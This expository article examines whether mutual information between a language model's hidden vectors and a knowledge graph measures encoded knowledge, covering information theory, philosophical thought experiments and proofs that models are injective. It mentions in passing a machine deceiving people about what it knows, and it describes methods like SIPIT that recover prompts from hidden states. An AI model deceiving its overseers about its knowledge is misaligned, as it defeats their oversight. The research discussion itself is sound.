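# Mutual information between model representations and external structure as a measure of encoded knowledge

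## Mutual information, hidden representations and knowledge graphs

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Since about 2020, some researchers who study language models have used it to investigate how much a neural network knows. They estimate the mutual information between the network's internal vectors and a description made without the network, such as a database of facts or a linguist's parse tree. They take a high value to mean that the network encodes much of the structure in that description. Others dispute this interpretation, mainly because a network that merely preserves its input also gets a high value, regardless of what it has learned.

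### Representations and probes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes a vector of activations for every token, often several hundred or several thousand numbers long, and the next layer computes new vectors from these. A hidden representation is the vector for a token, an entity or a sentence at a given layer, and it can depend on the whole sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". A vector that reflected only the word's spelling would be the same in both sentences. For a name made of several tokens, such as Lake Huron, researchers often average the tokens' vectors.

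To find out what the vectors encode, researchers usually train a probe, a separate model that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's frozen representations. If the probe predicts well on new examples, they conclude that the vectors encode the property. But its accuracy depends partly on the probe itself, because a weak probe can miss information that is present, and a strong one may learn to compute the property on its own.

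### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Lake Huron, part of, Great Lakes) or (Adam Smith, place of birth, Kirkcaldy). Each entity is a node, and each triple is an edge between two nodes. An entity's local graph consists of its neighbours and the edges that lead to them. Wikidata, a free public database, is a large knowledge graph.

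Research on the knowledge encoded in language models still relies on triples. *Inside-Out* (2025), which studies facts that a model encodes but doesn't output, defines knowledge over triples because their fixed form simplifies evaluation and helps control for ambiguous or easily guessed answers.

### Entropy and mutual information

The mathematics comes from the study of telephone and telegraph lines. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities. He asked that it vary smoothly with the probabilities, that it grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and that it come out the same when one splits a choice into two successive choices. Only one formula meets these demands, up to the unit of measurement:

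H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here T is the uncertain variable, p(t) is the probability of each value t, and the sum runs over all values. H(T) is the entropy, the average uncertainty about T, measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2, and an outcome that is certain has 0. Shannon set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Entropy and every quantity derived from it depend only on the probabilities.

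Now let someone see a second variable R, such as a vector, before guessing T. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains on average:

H(T|R) = Σ p(r) H(T|R = r)

The conditional entropy of T given R is the entropy of T for each value r, averaged according to how often r occurs. Learning a particular value of R can increase uncertainty about T, but Shannon showed that the average uncertainty never increases.

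Mutual information (MI) is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Mutual information (MI) is the average number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. It is symmetric, so knowing T reduces uncertainty about R by the same amount. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. If T has finitely many values, MI cannot exceed the entropy H(T).

The same quantity has a second form:

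I(T;R) = D(P_TR ‖ P_T P_R) = Σ p(t,r) log₂ [ p(t,r) / (p(t) p(r)) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when they are identical. The first distribution, P_TR, describes the pairs as they occur. The second describes the pairs after shuffling, which preserves the frequency of each t and each r but breaks the pairing between them. *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses this form as the definition because it also covers continuous variables. The notes add that MI, unlike a correlation coefficient, can compare variables of different kinds, so it is well suited to comparing vectors with graphs.

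### Four cities

In a small example graph, Paris and Lyon each have an edge to France, and Rome and Milan each have an edge to Italy. If one of the four cities is drawn uniformly at random, the two countries are equally likely, so the country has 1 bit of entropy. The mutual information between a city's vector and its country depends on which cities share a vector.

| Cities that share a vector | Uncertainty left about the country | MI with the country |
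|---|---|---|
| None: all four vectors differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lyon and Milan | 0.5 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Paris and Rome; Lyon and Milan | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the middle row, half of all draws are Lyon or Milan, which share a vector. Given that vector, the two countries are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The other half are Paris or Rome, where the vector determines the country and the uncertainty is 0 bits. The average uncertainty is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bit.

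The divergence gives the same answer. Paris's vector occurs with France in 1/4 of draws, but after shuffling it would do so in only 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the pair contributes 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 bit. Rome's vector and Italy contribute another 1/4 bit. The merged vector occurs with each country as often as it would after shuffling, so it contributes nothing.

An MI value always measures information about one specified structure. The vectors in the bottom row carry 0 bits about the country but 1 bit about whether a city is a capital, since they separate capitals from other cities perfectly.

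### What processing does to information

Going down the table, each row merges vectors that the row above kept apart, and the MI falls. This illustrates a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. For any function f,

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;f(R))

Applying a function to a variable can lose information about T but cannot add any. If f is injective, meaning that it gives different outputs for different inputs, it loses nothing. The proof is short. An injective function has an inverse on its outputs, so one can apply the theorem twice, first to f and then to the inverse:

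I(T;R) ≥ I(T;f(R)) ≥ I(T;f⁻¹(f(R))) = I(T;R)

The two ends are equal, so the middle term must equal them.

The theorem applies to the network because a representation is a function of the text that the network reads. If the network reads only a city's name, its representation cannot carry more bits about the country than the name does. The name carries the full 1 bit, since each name belongs to one city and each city to one country. Mutual information is calculated from the true joint probabilities of names and countries, so it measures what the name would tell a reader who already knows which country goes with each name. A person who has never heard of Lyon learns nothing about its country from the name.

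Researchers often want to know what a representation adds to something simpler. Conditional mutual information serves this purpose:

I(T;R|Z) = H(T|Z) − H(T|R,Z)

The conditional mutual information I(T;R|Z) is the average number of bits that R gives about T to someone who already knows Z. Pimentel and colleagues use it to compare a vector R with a baseline c(R) computed from that vector, such as the identity of the word without its context. Because c(R) is a function of R, the information that the vector adds to the baseline is a difference: I(T;R|c(R)) = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)).

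The subtraction works because the baseline is a function of the vector. Conditioning on an arbitrary Z can raise or lower the MI, as stated in the MIT notes. The four cities give an example of an increase. Paris and Milan have five letters and Lyon and Rome have four, so the length of the name carries 0 bits about the country. The vectors in the bottom row of the table also carry 0 bits about the country. But the length and the vector together identify the city, so given the length, the vectors carry 1 bit about the country.

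### The proposal

In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) proposed measuring the MI between a sentence's word vectors and its grammatical graph. In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) applied the idea to facts to compare language models before and after extra training on a knowledge graph.

Their definition runs as follows. Draw an entity at random from the graph. Let x be the vector that the model computes for the entity's name, and let g be the entity's local graph. The knowledge in the model is then

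MI(x;g) = D(P_xg ‖ P_x P_g)

or, in words, the number of bits that the vector gives on average about the local graph. Two assumptions stand behind this. Hou and colleagues suppose that the local graph contains all the factual knowledge about the entity, and that whatever knowledge the model has taken in should appear in the entity's vector.

They also simplify the graph by dropping the labels, directions and weights of its edges. The triple about Adam Smith's birth then becomes just an edge between Adam Smith and Kirkcaldy, the same edge that a triple about his dying there would have produced. They therefore measure information about which entities are neighbours, which is a good deal less than the information in the facts themselves.

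Part of MI's appeal was that a single number could measure a whole structure. Hou and Sachan objected that an earlier and popular probe for syntax, by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, tested only two features of a parse tree, the distance between words and their depth. MI covers the entire graph, which need not be a tree. Hou and Sachan warn, however, that the number needs careful interpretation. Four separate city vectors carry 1 bit about the country and 2 bits about which city it is. Each value is the maximum for its variable, and they differ because the two variables have different entropies. Hou and Sachan therefore rescale the MI to a fraction when comparing different kinds of graph.

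The method also avoids prompt templates. The common way to test a model for a fact is to have it complete a sentence such as "Adam Smith was born in", which requires a template for each relation. Hou and colleagues argue that the results depend heavily on the quality of the templates, and that nobody could write enough of them for a large graph. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) later supported the concern about relying on one way of asking. It tracked facts of five relations during training, with ten paraphrased prompts for each combination of dataset and task, and found that facts a model acquires on one task often fail to transfer to another. The method avoids prompting only partly, however, because someone still has to choose the input for which the model computes a vector, in this case the bare name.

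Hou and colleagues rely most heavily on the fact that injective functions leave MI unchanged. One model might encode the country along a single direction of its vectors, where the simplest probe would find it, while another might spread the same information over hundreds of dimensions in a code that no simple probe could read. Both get 1 bit as long as they give the four cities different vectors, so the measure does not depend on guessing the code in advance. For the same reason, four different vectors picked at random also get 1 bit, so MI cannot distinguish a model whose vectors group the cities by country from one whose vectors only identify each city.

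Work on MI has continued with larger models. *RADAR* (2026), for example, computes it on the hidden states of a language model trained to tell valid triples from invalid ones.

### The choice of entities and frequencies

Mutual information (MI) is a property of a joint probability distribution. A single pair, such as Paris's vector and Paris's local graph, has no MI in this sense because nothing about it is uncertain. In the setting that Pimentel and colleagues analyse, a trained network gives the same vector for the same text every time, so the uncertainty has to come from sampling entities or sentences, and the researcher decides how to sample them.

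The choice of how often to sample each city can change the mutual information (MI) more than the model does. For example, a model might give Lyon and Milan the same vector but Paris and Rome distinct ones. If Paris and Rome each have probability 0.4 and Lyon and Milan each have 0.1, the shared vector appears in a fifth of draws and the MI between vector and country is 0.8 bits. Swapping the probabilities lowers the MI to 0.2 bits, although the vectors are unchanged. If the sample contains only French cities, the MI is 0 for any set of vectors because the country is always France.

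Mutual information also depends on the number of entities. Suppose that N entities are equally likely and each has a unique local graph. The entropy of the local graph is then log₂ N, or about 10 bits for a thousand entities and 20 for a million. Any representation that gives each entity a distinct vector has that much mutual information with the graph, so a researcher could double the measured value by enlarging the sample from a thousand entities to a million, without changing the model.

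Published measurements differ in what counts as the sample. Pimentel and colleagues treat their corpus as a sample of running text, so a common word counts each time it occurs. Hou and colleagues treat the entities of the graph as the sample and take one vector for each, so China has the same weight as Mahalangur Himal, a section of the Himalayas.

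## Thought experiments on whether shared information is knowledge

Mutual information (MI) has a definite value once a researcher has chosen the entities and their frequencies. That value doesn't determine whether the shared information is knowledge, a question people have argued about mostly through imagined cases. Few of these cases involve a neural network, but they are useful because their inventors set the probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them.

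### The computer and its case

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of six posts on AI alignment, Flint (2021) asked what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate in one part of a closed system. He imagined a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and someone who points to a region of it and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint wanted to test that claim by looking only at physical states, without assuming in advance which parts are agents or computers. He wanted such a test because a robot vacuum cleaner might learn far more about its owners than anyone expected, and if a machine is deceiving people, they can't rely on its own reports to find out what it knows.

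The first candidate definition was that a region holds knowledge if it looks like its surroundings, as a paper map does. This definition fails for a map that a computer stores as zeros and ones. Mutual information avoids the problem because it is the same under any injective code, which is also why it appealed to Hou and colleagues.

Now suppose a computer with a camera scans the container for an object and writes the object's position to memory. A single run has no MI, so Flint imagines many runs with the object in different places. If there are eight equally likely places, the position has 3 bits of entropy. The memory carries 0 bits about the position before the scan and 3 bits afterwards. An observer who had never heard of computers could in principle discover this increase by tabulating the memory cells' states against the positions, but would need a great many runs.

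Photons from the object enter the camera, but they also strike everything else in the object's line of sight, including the computer's case. A photon can excite an electron in the case's surface or break a chemical bond. Over time, these changes leave an imprint that depends on where the object is, and the imprint's full microscopic detail might carry all 3 bits. Yet hardly anyone would say that the case knows where the object is.

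### A system's information about itself

The second counterexample is a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and gradually draws up a circuit diagram. The computer is clearly learning something. But the MI between any variable and itself is just its entropy:

I(X;X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X)

Comparing the computer with the whole container doesn't help, because the computer is part of the container, so its state R is a function of the container's state S. Whenever R is a function of S, knowing S leaves no uncertainty about R, so I(R;S) = H(R). The diagram makes no difference to this identity, which also holds for a rock.

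This case is weaker than the first. One commenter asked whether some part of the computer was accumulating knowledge about the whole, and separating the parts seems to fix the example. If one variable is the memory that holds the diagram, the other is the processor, and the processor's circuit varies from run to run, then the MI between them starts at zero and rises as the diagram grows.

A neural network's vector is a function of the text, so its mutual information with the text equals the vector's entropy. That entropy reflects only how many texts the network distinguishes and how often each occurs. Comparing the vector with a knowledge graph only partly avoids this problem, because a city's name already determines its place in the graph.

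Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because MI does not measure whether the information is useful and accessible. He was interested in the kind of knowledge that lets an entity pursue goals effectively. In a later exchange, he wrote that a vacuum cleaner with stored videos of people would worry him less than one with a sophisticated grasp of human psychology, even if the videos contained all the data needed to infer that psychology.

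Usefulness is also hard to define, and requiring actual use is too strict. Suppose someone surveys a coastline, draws an accurate map and loses it before anyone can use it. Knowledge accumulated while the map was being drawn, though no action ever depended on it. This example counts against an idea Flint considered in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), that knowledge accumulates when an entity's actions become better tuned to its particular environment. Requiring actual use would also exclude the facts studied in *Inside-Out*, which a model encodes but doesn't output.

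### Accessibility as a later addition

Some readers thought the simple definition was the right place to start. One proposed accepting that knowledge is just MI, for any physical object, and building richer notions on top. The next notion would be know-how, the ability to take part successfully in a pattern, which even a screw has when it fits a threaded hole. Learning would be a tendency to get better with experience at meeting a stated goal. Information would be accessible relative to a goal if having it improved the object's ability to reach that goal. When a noise in the street slightly shifts a sleeper's cells, the sleeper shares information with the noise, but the information is inaccessible if the shift never affects anything the sleeper does.

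On this view, the computer's case and its memory both have knowledge, but only the memory's knowledge is accessible for the goal of fetching the object. The disagreement with Flint is then partly about what "knowledge" means. He liked the idea of know-how but replied that it requires someone to define a goal, which he had hoped to avoid. This is less of an obstacle for a trained network, since the researcher can name a task, such as completing triples.

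Another suggestion was to limit the effort that an observer may spend on extraction. A rock would then contain very little knowledge, because reverse-engineering its atoms is so hard. Flint thought this was on the right track, but the result depends heavily on what counts as effort. One reader suggested conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the fact when given the object as input. This measure applies to a single object and doesn't require probabilities, but it ignores the program's running time. For example, a computer might store only cryptographic hashes of what it observes, which are scrambled summaries that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. A short program can try every possible observation until one matches the hash. Measured by program length, the observation is easy to extract, even though the search might take longer than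 the age of the universe.

### The level of description

Other readers tried to rule out the computer case as a counterexample by describing the system less finely. The imprint on the case consists of tiny differences, so one commenter expected less precise measurement to lose its information but preserve the computer's record. Another argued similarly that moving a few atoms of a moon rock would destroy its correlation with human history, whereas a ship could be a few atoms out of position and still produce the same map.

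The data-processing inequality supports this reply. A coarse description is a function of a fine one, so coarsening cannot raise the MI. A suitable level of description could leave the memory with 3 bits and the case with almost none, but someone has to choose that level. The commenter duck_master, replying to the series' opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), welcomed this dependence on the level of description and argued that MI is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world. On this view, a rock described as a quantum object knows about human affairs, while the same rock described as an everyday object knows only roughly what it is made of and how it got its larger cracks.

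Flint gave another example that coarsening doesn't remove. He considered restricting MI to digital states, such as the zeros and ones of a memory, and objected that a video camera left running would then accumulate far more knowledge than a human, who is much better at building models of the world and acting on them. The camera's files are digital and robust, and can be read without a microscope. The camera is also more like a language model than the case is. A network that copied its input into its vectors would, like the camera, store a large amount of legible information without understanding any of it.

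### What the observer already knows

Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, questioned whether the case has high MI with the object's position in the first place. He used the example of a one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit A of a message with a random bit B of a secret key. The encrypted bit C is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. When B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of A, an observer who sees C learns nothing about A:

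I(A;C) = 0, but I(A;C|B) = H(A)

An observer with the key recovers A exactly. Photons from the object reach the case along with many other influences. To an observer who is uncertain about those influences, the imprint is just noise, as it would be to someone without the key. Varma conceded that an observer with more certain prior beliefs about those influences would find information in the imprint, as people do with photographic film.

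He is right that the answer depends on the prior, but the cipher hides A completely only if the key, B, is perfectly random. If B is 1 only a tenth of the time and A is a fair bit, C carries 0.53 bits about A. Weak traces also add up. If one spot on the case records a fair bit and gets it wrong 40% of the time, it carries only 0.03 bits about it. A hundred such spots with independent errors together carry more than 0.8 bits, because their majority is right about 98% of the time. The information would stay hidden only if the observer were uncertain about influences that affect the whole surface together.

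The cipher example also applies to names and countries. Suppose an observer has two atlases, the true one and one that swaps France and Italy, and considers them equally likely to be correct. For this observer, the name "Lyon" carries 0 bits about the country. Given the correct atlas, it carries 1 bit. The usual calculation of MI assumes the correct atlas, but a model has to learn the atlas in training. One could instead treat the atlas as the uncertain variable and measure how many bits a trained model carries about it, which would require probabilities over many possible worlds and the models trained in them.

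### Dretske on signals and beliefs

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build a theory of knowledge from Shannon's mathematics. He had to change the mathematics because Shannon's quantities are averages, whereas a person knows some particular thing. Dretske therefore defined the content of a single signal. By his definition, a signal carries the information that a city is in France if the probability that the city is in France is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but below 1 given the receiver's prior knowledge alone.

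An example of this difference is the earlier case where only Lyon and Milan share a vector and the MI between vector and country is 0.5 bit. In Dretske's terms, Paris's vector carries the information that the city is in France, but Lyon's carries no information about its country.

Interest in such unaveraged quantities has revived. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) contrasts Shannon's focus on averages with local measures of information, and uses one to analyse learning. The simplest local measure is the logarithm inside the divergence formula for MI, taken for one pair of values. Unlike MI, it can be negative. If Paris, Rome and Milan share a vector, the probability of France given that vector is 1/3, down from 1/2, so the value for Paris is log₂ (2/3), or about −0.58 bits. The vector makes the correct country for Paris less probable, even though the MI over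 all four cities is still positive, at 0.31 bits.

Dretske then defined knowledge as belief that is caused or sustained by the corresponding information. The computer's case has no beliefs, so the problem of the photons doesn't arise. He still had to explain what turns information into a belief, and his answer involves discarding some of the information. A photograph of a cup of coffee conveys that the cup has coffee in it, but also the cup's colour and how full it is. A system that has the concept of a cup of coffee must treat cups alike even if they differ in colour or fullness.

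If a network with separate vectors for two French and two Italian cities came to use one vector per country, its information about the city would fall from 2 bits to 1, while its information about the country would stay the same. On Dretske's account, this loss is a step towards having the concept of a French city, which is a problem for anyone who treats more information as more knowledge. Language models provably discard almost nothing of their input, so one would have to look for the concept in how later computation processes the vectors.

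### Systematic error

On Dretske's definition, no signal can carry the information that Paris is in Italy, because it isn't, though a person can still believe it. MI can't distinguish correct information from such false beliefs. Suppose a model's vector is a single number, +1 for cities it assigns to France and −1 for cities it assigns to Italy, and the model is always right. A second model uses the same code but assigns every city to the wrong country, which reverses all the signs. Because this reversal is an injective function, both vectors have the same MI with the cities' true countries, 1 bit.

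Models that make some mistakes do worse than the model that makes only mistakes:

| Cities assigned to the right country | MI between assigned and true country |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.31 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.31 bits |
| 0 | 1 bit |

An observer who knows the true joint probabilities can recover the right countries by reversing the last model's answers, and the model's MI score reflects what that observer can do. The score can be positive even when the errors aren't perfectly reversible. With three equally likely countries, a model that is never right and makes each possible mistake equally often still gets 0.58 bits. Local measures don't separate these errors from correct answers, since in the two-country case each wrongly assigned city has a value of +1 bit, just as it would if the model were right.

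A defender of MI could reply that the second model has learned the grouping correctly and has only swapped two names. That seems partly fair, but a person who reliably sends travellers for Paris to Italy doesn't know where Paris is. Trained models could plausibly make consistent errors like this too. *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* points out that learning from what other agents have learned, or from artificially generated data, can be biased, and a language model trained on texts that repeat a misconception could learn it.

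Dretske explained error by proposing that an internal state gets its meaning from the information it carries during a learning period. If the state later occurs in the wrong circumstances, it keeps that meaning and is false. Jerry Fodor and other critics objected that there is no principled way to say when the learning period ends. For a neural network, the end of training often provides a cutoff. The explanation still does not easily account for a model whose errors were present throughout training, because its states never carried the information they are supposed to mean.

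### Harding's three conditions

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) applied the philosophical debate to language models. It proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input: the pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

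Under the third condition, a representation must be capable of being wrong, though it need not actually be wrong. Harding argues that a state which could never be wrong merely varies with its surroundings and doesn't represent anything. The imprint on the computer's case is such a state. If it differs from the usual imprint for a given position, the case hasn't made a mistake, because nothing depends on what the imprint is supposed to indicate. One can apply the condition to a language model by altering Paris's vector to resemble that of an Italian city. If the model then answers questions about Paris as though it were in Italy, the altered vector misrepresents Paris. Such experiments are also relevant to the second condition, since they show whether the model's answers depend on the vector.

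MI is relevant only to the first of Harding's conditions. The model that swaps France and Italy could meet all three, because its vectors carry information about the country, its answers may depend on those vectors, and the vectors misrepresent every city. The conditions are for representation, and a representation can be false, so to credit the model with knowledge, one would also have to check its answer for each city against the graph.

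## Proofs that a language model keeps all the information in its input

Language models almost automatically meet Harding's first condition, which is that a pattern of activations carries information about a property. Under mild assumptions, a model's vectors carry exactly as much information about any property as its input text does, both before and after training.

### The theorem of Pimentel and colleagues

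Pimentel and colleagues stated the result for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They assumed that every vector is unique, so that BERT never gives the same vector to two words in different sentences, or at different positions in one sentence. Let S be a random sentence, BERT(S) the sequence of its vectors, and T any property, such as the part of speech of the third word. No two sentences then share their vectors, so BERT is injective and has an inverse, BERT⁻¹, that turns the vectors back into the sentence. As with any injective function, applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

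I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about T as the sentence does. The proof doesn't depend on what BERT learned in training. It requires only that an inverse exists, even if nobody can compute it. The inverse is defined only for vectors that the network produces from text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that when researchers alter a model's activations directly, the result almost surely matches no prompt.

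If every single vector is unique, then one word's vector determines the whole sentence around it. Pimentel and colleagues used this to work out what a perfect probe would find. The information that the vector adds to the identity of the word, W, would be

I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W)

This formula gives the number of bits that the sentence adds to the word, for example how much context helps in deciding whether "love" is a noun or a verb. BERT doesn't appear in it, so any other network with unique vectors would give the same answer. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we learn about language from a perfect probe, not about the representations. They also dismissed the worry that a strong probe might learn the task instead of finding structure in the vectors, because the two are no different in terms of mutual information (MI).

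Their weakest step is the uniqueness assumption. They defended it by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and that vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never repeat. But a network computes its vectors from its input, and if all its weights were zero, every sentence would get the same vector. There was also reason to suspect that real networks merge some inputs, since attention averages over tokens and normalisation discards the scale of a vector.

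### Why different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Most current large language models are decoder-only, which means the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. BERT's vectors also depend on later tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

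The theorem covers all prompts up to some maximum length, written in a finite vocabulary. It assumes that the model's initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that the model is then trained for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1, no two different prompts have the same vector at their last token.

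The network's components must also be real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Exponentials, tanh and the common activation function GELU qualify, but the activation function ReLU doesn't because it has a kink at zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots.

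For two different prompts s and s′, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and r for the last-token vector. This function is real-analytic in θ and is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. To show that collisions occupy no volume, one therefore needs only a single choice of weights for which h isn't zero. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off the rest of the network, so that the last vector is just the token's embedding plus an embedding of its position, and choose embeddings that differ. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position copies the token from the first place where they differ. Random initial weights then have probability 0 of producing a collision. This holds for all prompts at once because there are finitely many pairs.

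With probability 1, training by gradient descent doesn't create collisions, because each step is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Except on a set with no volume, a step stretches and bends the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, and so still avoid the collisions. The theorem only rules out equal vectors, so a model may still learn to give two paraphrases vectors that are very close.

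Someone could still cause collisions deliberately, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, which would then also identify the prompt.

### Collision tests and the recovery of prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors, and found no two that matched. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions. Tests like these cover only a tiny share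 of all possible prompts. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, single-token prompts alone make more than 34 billion pairs.

If the vectors determine the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. The team's algorithm, SIPIT, takes the vectors at every position of one layer and works from left to right. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps this token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to choose candidates and usually finds the right token much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

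*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), an independent study, tested a different search method on the last layer of GPT-2. The method recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, and its errors were mostly common function words. The released SIPIT code recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods. No efficient algorithm yet recovers a prompt from the last token's vector alone, although the theorem guarantees that this vector is enough.

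Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as helpful for probing because it means that the information is still there when a probe fails. Pimentel and colleagues took the same property as a reason to doubt probing as a whole. Both are right about MI, because a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, and a successful one may have found only what was already in the text. For example, SIPIT recovers the name "Lyon" from the vectors without recovering anything about France.

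### Finite precision, noise and averaging

The proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so this overlap hardly affects MI, which weights prompts by how often they occur.

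Information can also be lost when prompts are more orderly. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that when two sequences differ only by a repeated last token, their final vectors can get closer as the sequences get longer, until the difference is too small for the computer to store. Entity names are much too short for this to matter.

Many users also quantise a model, storing its numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of several models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the activations is more likely to cause them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, did this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. The loss of information can still be small. If 1,713 separate pairs collided among 100,000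 equally likely prompts, the MI with the prompt would fall from 16.6 bits by only about 0.03 bits.

Von Strauss also pointed out that the proof does not cover common training practices, such as clipping gradients and updating weights in low precision. For most real models, the case for injectivity therefore rests partly on the collision tests. Several papers from 2026 still take the theorem as their starting point. In one of them, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) studies how much noise would hide a prompt. A trained inverter exactly recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes from clean vectors, but none after Bell added suitable noise.

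Adding noise to a model's vectors before measuring MI could help reveal what the model has learned. If a model places Paris near Lyon and Rome near Milan, moderate noise will obscure which city a vector represents before it obscures the country. If the vectors are placed randomly, noise that obscures the city tends to obscure the country too. But the researcher chooses the amount of noise, and the ranking of two models could depend on that choice.

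Averaging the vectors of a name's tokens can also lose information, since different sets of vectors can have the same mean. Nikolaou and colleagues prove their result only for the last token, but their argument probably extends to the average, because it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. For a given list of entities, a researcher can check whether any two averages coincide.

### Random vectors for the four cities

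The consequence for knowledge graphs is an inference from these results. Pimentel and colleagues wrote about grammar and Nikolaou and colleagues about prompts, and neither group derived it. Suppose that each entity has its own name, that the model gives each name its own vector X, and that the graph fixes each entity's local graph G. Then the vector determines the name, the name determines the entity, and the entity determines the local graph. Given the vector, no uncertainty remains:

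I(X;G) = H(G) − H(G|X) = H(G)

The mutual information equals the entropy of the local graph regardless of what the model has learned. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that this is true even of an untrained decoder-only model with random weights.

In the example of the four cities, each local graph is a single edge to a country, so its entropy is 1 bit. Here are two numbers per city, picked without any regard to geography:

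| City | Random vector | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0.31, −1.20) | France |
| Lyon | (−0.87, 0.45) | France |
| Rome | (1.42, 0.08) | Italy |
| Milan | (−0.15, −0.66) | Italy |

All four vectors differ, so each one determines the country and the MI is 1 bit. No trained model can do better.

The same vectors also carry 1 bit about a false graph that puts Lyon in Italy and Rome in France, because each vector still determines a country. The same would be true of a trained model with four separate vectors, so its 1 bit about the true graph can't be evidence that it has learned that graph.

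The measure has the same problem when names are ambiguous. If the graph contains both Paris in France and Paris in Texas, and the model reads only the name, some uncertainty about the local graph remains, so the MI is lower than H(G). But it still equals the MI between the name and the local graph for every injective model, trained or not. The amount of information about facts stored in the weights is a separate quantity, which experiments with synthetic facts can measure.

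The distance between vectors, like the mere fact that they differ, may not show what a model has learned. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the distance between the vectors for its hardest-to-separate prompts, relative to the average vector length. This distance stayed near its initial value of about 0.2 throughout training. However, it measures only separation, not whether related entities lie close together.

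### Apparent forgetting in late layers

Wang, Ding and Zou (2025) reported results in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* that seem to contradict these proofs. They defined a model's understanding as the MI between a sentence and its representation, and estimated it by how many of the sentence's tokens a decoder (here, a separate model that maps vectors to tokens) could recover. In OPT-2.7b, a decoder-only language model, recovery improved up to the middle layers and then declined, a decline they called forgetting. In RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, recovery declined gradually from the start.

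They connected recovery to MI through Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain one can be about something that one usually guesses correctly. If P is the share of tokens recovered, |V| the size of the vocabulary and H_b(P) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P, the average MI per token is at least

P log₂(|V| − 1) − H_b(P)

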